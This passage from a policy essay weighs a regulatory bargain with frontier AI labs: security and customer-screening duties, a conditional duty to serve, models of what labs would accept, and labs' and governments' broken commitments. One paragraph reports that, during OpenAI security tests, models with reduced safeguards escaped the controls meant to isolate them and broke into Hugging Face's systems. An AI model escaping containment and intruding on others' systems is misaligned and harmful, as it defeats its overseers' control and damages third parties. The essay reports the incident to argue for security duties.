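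Interoperability rules would let customers combine or switch between companies' products. For AI, they could require a common format for sending requests and connecting tools, so that a developer could replace one lab's model with another's without rewriting its software. A regulator could test compliance by making the switch itself. It could not guarantee that the software would work equally well with the new model, because models respond differently to the same instructions.

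A regulator could easily check a price limit, since labs publish their prices, but it would also need a quality standard. Otherwise, a lab could obey the limit by giving each request less computing power, which would make the answers worse. Goldstein and Salib's arguments for leaving the market alone count against both rules. A price limit would cut into the temporary profits that, in their view, encourage innovation. Costs also fall so fast that a limit could soon be too high to matter, and a quality standard based on this year's best model would need updating almost as quickly. A non-discrimination rule avoids most of these problems, because it compares how a lab treats two customers at the same moment and doesn't require anyone to know the right price.

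### Protecting models and checking users

The most basic security duty is to protect a model's weights. A thief who copies them has the model, can remove its safeguards and can't be made to give it back. The theft may also go unnoticed, because the lab still has the original. A duty to prevent every theft would therefore be hard to enforce, for much the same reason as a limit on catastrophic risk.

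An inspector can still check many things, such as who has access to the weights and whether hired hackers can reach them. The law could also set numerical limits, such as how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights each day. If the limit were 20 gigabytes and the model took up two terabytes, a thief using the network would need at least 100 days to copy it. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive, so the lab would need physical controls too. Nobody knows what the strongest measures would cost. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a national security plan for frontier AI, proposes a small pilot to find out. It also proposes that the National Security Agency help labs and data centres detect threats.

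Recent failures suggest that the duty should extend beyond the lab's own staff. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release to selected organisations. Reaching a model is less serious than stealing its weights, but it defeats the purpose of a limited release. A model can also cause a breach from inside. During security tests at OpenAI, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI draws on that incident and asks governments to require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control.

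The other main security duty is to check who is using a dangerous model. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities and examine risky customers more closely, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes expanding similar checks in AI. Compliance is fairly easy to test, because a regulator can send testers with false documents and count how many are approved.

### Serving everyone and refusing dangerous users

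These checks conflict with a duty to serve. A gas company seldom needs to ask what a household wants the gas for. But suppose a lab has a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A small security firm wants to use it to test a hospital's computers, with the hospital's permission. A criminal group also applies, posing as a security firm with the same job. An unconditional duty to serve would require the lab to supply both. But if the lab can refuse anyone it considers a risk, it could also turn away the honest firm for competing with the lab's own security product.

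Screening customers is difficult because even a check that catches most criminals can refuse mostly honest people. Suppose 10,000 customers apply to a lab and 20 of them are criminals. The lab's check catches 95 percent of the criminals and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It refuses 19 criminals and 499 honest customers, so about 96 percent of the customers it refuses are honest.

AT&T's ban on outside equipment raised a similar question, which the FCC settled by replacing the company's veto with technical standards. A conditional duty to serve would apply the same idea to dangerous AI:

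1. The lab serves everyone on equal terms when the model or feature poses no special danger.
2. For dangerous abilities, the regulator publishes the conditions a customer must meet, such as a verified identity, written permission from the owner of the system it will test, and adequate security of its own.
3. The lab must serve any customer who meets the conditions, including a competitor, and must refuse anyone who doesn't.
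4. A customer who is refused gets a reason within a few days and can appeal to the regulator, which can examine sensitive evidence in private.

In the example, the security firm would send the hospital's written permission, and the regulator could call the hospital to confirm it. The criminals would have to forge a permission that passed the same check. If appeals cleared 450 of the 499 honest customers and let one more criminal through by mistake, the lab would refuse 49 honest customers and serve two criminals. Windsurf's case would have been easy to decide under these rules, because a possible sale to OpenAI would not have been a listed reason to refuse.

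Two criminals may still be too many if the model is dangerous enough. The regulator could then tighten the conditions for access, or keep the ability off the market until the checks improved. It could also count successful appeals to see how often the checks refused legitimate users, and send in testers posing as criminals to see how often they were let through.

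## Would labs agree, and would the deal hold?

Congress can impose duties on a lab without its consent, but a bargain needs the lab's agreement. A lab will agree only if it expects to do at least as well with the deal as without it. That depends partly on whether it trusts the government to keep its side of the deal, and the public likewise worries about whether the lab will keep its own.

### What a lab would accept

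A lab accepts a deal when

pV + (1 − p)W − D ≥ (1 − h)C + hH

The left side is the value of the deal to the lab. The lab is worth V while the protection lasts and W if the government withdraws it. The chance that the protection lasts is p, and the duties cost D. The right side is what the lab expects without a deal. The lab is then worth C if competition continues and H under a harsh law that offers nothing in return, and the chance of that law is h.

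Suppose competition is worth 100 to a lab, and a harsh law would reduce that to 40. Protection is worth 120 if it lasts but only 90 if the government later withdraws it, because by then the lab has organised its business around being protected, as AT&T had. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the deal is worth 105 before subtracting the cost of the duties. With a 30 percent chance of the harsh law, the lab expects 82 without a deal, so it will accept duties that cost up to 23. With no chance of the law, it expects 100 without a deal and will accept duties that cost up to 5.

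In this example, most of what the public gets comes from the threat of the harsh law. A ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of that law adds 6 to the duties the lab will accept, compared with 3 for the same increase in the chance that the protection lasts.

The table adapts the example to different kinds of developer. All the figures are invented, and the follower is assumed to get the same protection as the leader.

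| Developer | Competition | Harsh law | Protection lasts | Protection ends | Most it accepts, 30 percent threat | Most it accepts, no threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 100 | 40 | 120 | 90 | 23 | 5 |
| Leader | 150 | 60 | 155 | 135 | 22 | −5 |
| Follower | 40 | 20 | 80 | 30 | 21 | 15 |
| Open-weight developer | 30 | 5 | 34 | 26 | 7.5 | 0 |

The leading lab expects to win anyway, so without a threat the government would have to pay it to join. The lab that is behind gains so much from protection that it would give up more than a third of what it would be worth under competition. A voluntary deal could therefore attract the labs that are behind but not the one with the most capable model.

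The same duty can also burden some developers much more than others. A closed lab might lose 3 points by monitoring users for dangerous requests, but an open-weight developer might lose 20, far more than it would accept, because it would have to stop giving its models away.

When a lab weighs safety duties against market protection, only the extra cost of those duties matters. A lab loses nothing by promising a test it already runs, or one it expects to skip without anyone noticing. If a lab signs quickly, the duties may be weak.

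### What the labs' behaviour suggests

Altman's comparison of AI to a utility is poor evidence that OpenAI would accept utility duties. At an infrastructure conference run by the investment company BlackRock in March 2026, he said that people would "buy it from us on a meter" (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*). He was describing a way to charge for AI by the token (Tech Newsday, *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter*, 2026). Regulated utilities also charge by usage, but a commission sets their rates.

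Investors don't expect the profits of a utility. Anthropic's IPO in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened 34 percent above the IPO price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

If a commission decided that Anthropic had $200 billion of invested capital and allowed it a 9 percent return, the company's profit would be $18 billion a year. Shareholders who bought at the $1.5 trillion valuation would need $135 billion a year to earn 9 percent on what they paid. Such rate oversight would wipe out most of the share price, and it is hard to think of any protection that would make up for that.

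The share price is much weaker evidence about safety duties, because it combines hopes for growth with guesses about regulation, and nobody can separate the two. Investors also bought shares after the company had warned of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Insull wanted regulation because competition made it expensive to borrow. Anthropic has no such problem, since its share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But its amended securities filing in November showed $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power, along with third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).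 At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for them, so a duty to slow down would cost it far more than a duty to run tests.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original October filing the same way. On this reading, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if that fails. In another amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. That month Amodei also asked for legal speed limits on self-improvement, which is compatible with the business plan if the limits apply to every lab.

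Anthropic might also accept more duties than profit alone would justify. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so the founders could agree to a deal that other shareholders disliked, or refuse one that the public badly needed.

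Labs bear some safety costs without any deal. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A law against releasing a model that failed the same tests would have cost OpenAI nothing extra in this case, but it would still have been useful, because without it OpenAI was free to relax its standards.

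The threat of public ownership helped persuade AT&T to negotiate in 1913, and Senator Sanders's plan to put half the labs' shares in a public fund could put similar pressure on the labs. If shareholders received nothing for those shares, a 5 percent chance of the plan becoming law would reduce a lab's expected value from 100 to 97.5. The lab in the first example would then accept duties costing 7.5 instead of 5. That gain is modest, and the plan would have to look much more likely to pass before it changed the negotiations. The labs have more reason to fear the powers the executive branch already has.

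### Do labs keep their promises?

OpenAI once had a profit limit somewhat like a utility's. In 2019 its nonprofit set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In late 2024 investors provided $6.6 billion on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI adopted a structure without profit caps, according to an article from The Fletcher School at Tufts University.

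Altman announced in May 2025 that OpenAI would remove the cap. He explained that demand for AI tools had been much greater than the company expected and that it needed more capital (Fortune, 2025). He also told employees that the cap had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate AI, but not now that there were many strong competitors.

OpenAI could not make the change alone, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities. It reached an agreement with them in October 2025. According to *Built to benefit everyone*, by the chair of OpenAI's board (Taylor, 2025), the nonprofit kept control and received shares worth about $130 billion. Those shares made up roughly a quarter of the company.

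A simplified example shows what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion and could receive at most $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $3 trillion, the nonprofit would get $2 trillion under the cap but only $750 billion from a quarter of the shares. If the company paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $100 billion from the shares. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse if it makes the very large payouts the cap was designed for.

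Anthropic broke a promise that concerned safety more directly. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the new version. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had come out. Second, the federal government had made little progress on AI safety. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND had called security against the most capable foreign intelligence services "currently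 not possible". Semafor repeated an executive's comment that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced the pause with published safety goals that it calls "nonbinding". It also promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. By the end of May it had issued three more versions of the policy, according to a list on its website.

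In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards its policy required against chemical and biological weapons, and it kept them. It dropped the pause before reaching the levels where pausing might have become very expensive, which is roughly what the acceptance condition predicts for a promise that nobody else can enforce. Many outside observers thought the company had broken its word. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*), which goes too far given that Anthropic kept the safeguards.

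Competition explains much of both changes, which is an argument for binding every lab at once. A law could address the fear of falling behind American rivals and require a lab to ask permission before changing its policy, but it would not make the thresholds less ambiguous.

### Do governments keep theirs?

A lab could demand an explicit contract, which the utilities lacked when states opened their markets to competitors. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held the federal government liable for breach of contract after a new law barred the accounting treatment that regulators had promised to savings and loans.

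In the 1980s hundreds of savings and loan associations failed, and the federal insurer could not afford to pay all their depositors. Regulators asked healthier institutions and outside investors to take over the failing ones. A buyer that took over an association with $100 million in debts and $80 million in assets, for example, would be $20 million worse off. To attract buyers, regulators let them count this shortfall as an asset called "supervisory goodwill" and use it to meet the minimum capital requirement.

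Congress banned this accounting in 1989. Three institutions that had relied on the promise sued. Regulators had seized two of them for having too little capital, and the third survived by raising private money. The Court ruled that Congress could change the law but that the government owed damages for breaking its contracts.

The seven justices in the majority disagreed about the reason for their decision. Four read the contracts as a kind of insurance, with the government agreeing to bear the cost if the rules changed. The other three thought a government promise about future regulation had to be unmistakable, and found that this one was. To satisfy both groups, a lab would be wise to have its contract state plainly what it would receive if the law changed.

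In the first example, withdrawing protection costs the lab 30. If the government had to pay the lab 30 when it withdrew protection, the deal would be worth 120 either way, and the lab would accept duties costing up to 38 instead of 23. If the odds of withdrawal really are even, the guarantee costs the government an expected 15, which equals the increase in duties the lab would accept. If the government knows it will keep its promise and the lab merely doubts it, the guarantee costs the government almost nothing.

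*Winstar* is also a warning, because the government had promised to relax a safety rule. The minimum capital requirement existed to stop these institutions from failing, and counting a shortfall in their accounts as capital hid how weak they were. A contract with a lab should therefore never guarantee that safety rules will not change. It could promise compensation if Congress ended a liability cap early, while leaving regulators free to demand better tests.

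Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom to learn how governments make such promises believable. Many procedures worked, provided something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, companies would not make long-term investments. In some countries it might require inflexible rules, and in others public ownership might be the only workable choice.

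Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, found that investment in Britain's telephone network jumped even though the country had no constitutional protection against the government changing its mind. One safeguard was British Telecom's licence. If the company objected to a change in its terms, the regulator had to refer the matter to a separate competition body. Independent regulators can also be a safeguard. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, attributes their spread across Europe partly to governments' wish to make credible promises to private utilities. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it gives labs less assurance that the government will keep its promises.

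Unlike telephone companies, AI labs have invested enormous sums without any long-term promise from regulators, so the government needs credibility mainly to get them to accept duties rather than to invest. Inflexible rules also suit AI less well than telephone networks, because models change every few months. A deal could set the procedure for changing technical standards without locking in the standards.

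### Washington's interventions in 2026

The US government gave the labs little reason to trust it in 2026. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company cut off access for all its customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed that someone had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, but that other companies' models already had the capabilities this method revealed.

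A senior government official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the model, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Outsiders can't judge who was right without the evidence.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would let officials test its frontier models before release and assign staff to work on the officials' concerns. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" and points out that the dispute threatened Anthropic's plans to sell shares. In July, sources told CNBC that the White House had begun to decide which companies could use new models, though an official denied that it approved releases (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating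 access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

These actions made a promise of protection less believable and harsh treatment more likely. In the first example, suppose the chance that protection lasts falls from 50 to 30 percent, while the chance of harsh treatment without a deal rises from 30 to 50 percent. The deal is then worth 99 to the lab before subtracting the cost of the duties, and the lab expects 70 without a deal. It would therefore accept duties costing 29, more than before, even though it trusts the government less.

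An agreement made under that kind of pressure may not last. A friendlier administration would remove the threat, and with it the lab's reason to comply, unless the duties were already in a statute. Anthropic itself asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts in its June statement.

### Devices that could bind both sides

Four devices could make a deal harder to break. Each has a weakness that another can partly cover.

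| Device | Effect on the lab | Effect on the government | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Courts can enforce the duties | Officials can't cancel the protection by order | A later Congress can repeal it |
| Forfeitable bond | The lab loses a deposit if it breaks a defined duty | A matching contract makes the government pay for early withdrawal | It works only for breaches that someone can prove |
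| Licence conditions | The lab can't release a model until it meets them | The regulator must follow a set procedure to change them | The regulator may be afraid to revoke the licence |
| Expiry date | The lab must earn a renewal | Congress has to reconsider the deal | The lab has less to lose as the date approaches |

A bond is money a lab hands over in advance and gets back if it keeps its promises. Suppose a lab could gain $5 billion by skipping a required test and releasing a model early, but had a 50 percent chance of getting caught and losing protection worth $4 billion. The threat of losing that protection deters cheating, as the threat of losing a valuable charter does for a bank, but the expected loss is only $2 billion. If the lab would also forfeit a bond of more than $6 billion when caught, its expected loss would exceed the gain. Anthropic could afford that, since $6 billion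 is 0.4 percent of its value when it sold its shares.

If the early release could bring in $100 billion, the bond would have to be more than $196 billion, and no lab would agree to that. Bonds can discourage ordinary corner-cutting, but when the possible gain is that large, a regulator needs the power to block the release.

An independent trustee should hold the deposit, and a court should decide whether the lab has broken its promise. Otherwise an administration could keep the money because of an unrelated dispute, such as the Pentagon's with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

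A licence is useful only if the government is willing to take it away. The June order took a model used by hundreds of millions of people out of service for more than two weeks, but customers could turn to other labs. If the government protected one lab by keeping rivals out, it would find a shutdown much harder, as Ohio did with FirstEnergy. A liability cap or preemption avoids this problem because it leaves competitors in place.

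In the last year of a ten-year deal, a lab has little protection left to lose, so it may be tempted to neglect its safety duties. Congress could decide on renewal two years early and base the decision on the lab's record. It could also let the protection expire while the safety duties continue. If both ended together, a lab that no longer valued its protection could escape the duties by waiting.

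### Developers and regulators abroad

Even a deal that held in the United States would not bind a Chinese developer such as Moonshot. A foreign company that wanted American customers might agree to meet the same standards, but Moonshot could decline and keep publishing the weights of its models, which trail the leading closed models by about three months.

Foreign competition affects what American labs would accept. Suppose it reduces the value of protection in the first example from 120 to 105. With even odds that the protection lasts, the deal is worth 97.5 before the duties. The lab would accept duties costing 15.5 if it were threatened with a harsh law, but without that threat it would refuse the deal even with no duties.

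An American deal can't override European law either. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models there, wherever they are based. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion, based on its annualized third-quarter revenue. Preemption would remove only the laws of American states, and an American liability cap would not stop a European court from awarding damages under its own law. The labs would have to comply with both systems, so the deal would give them less certainty than it appeared to.

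Labs would probably ask for a clause that relaxed their duties if a foreign rival overtook them. The contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already list an appendix about competitors. Such a clause would be reasonable for a limit on the pace of development, but a lab should not judge whether its rival had pulled ahead. A regulator could decide that from tests of both companies' models. The clause should not cover security duties, because a foreign rival's progress is no reason to guard an American model less carefully.
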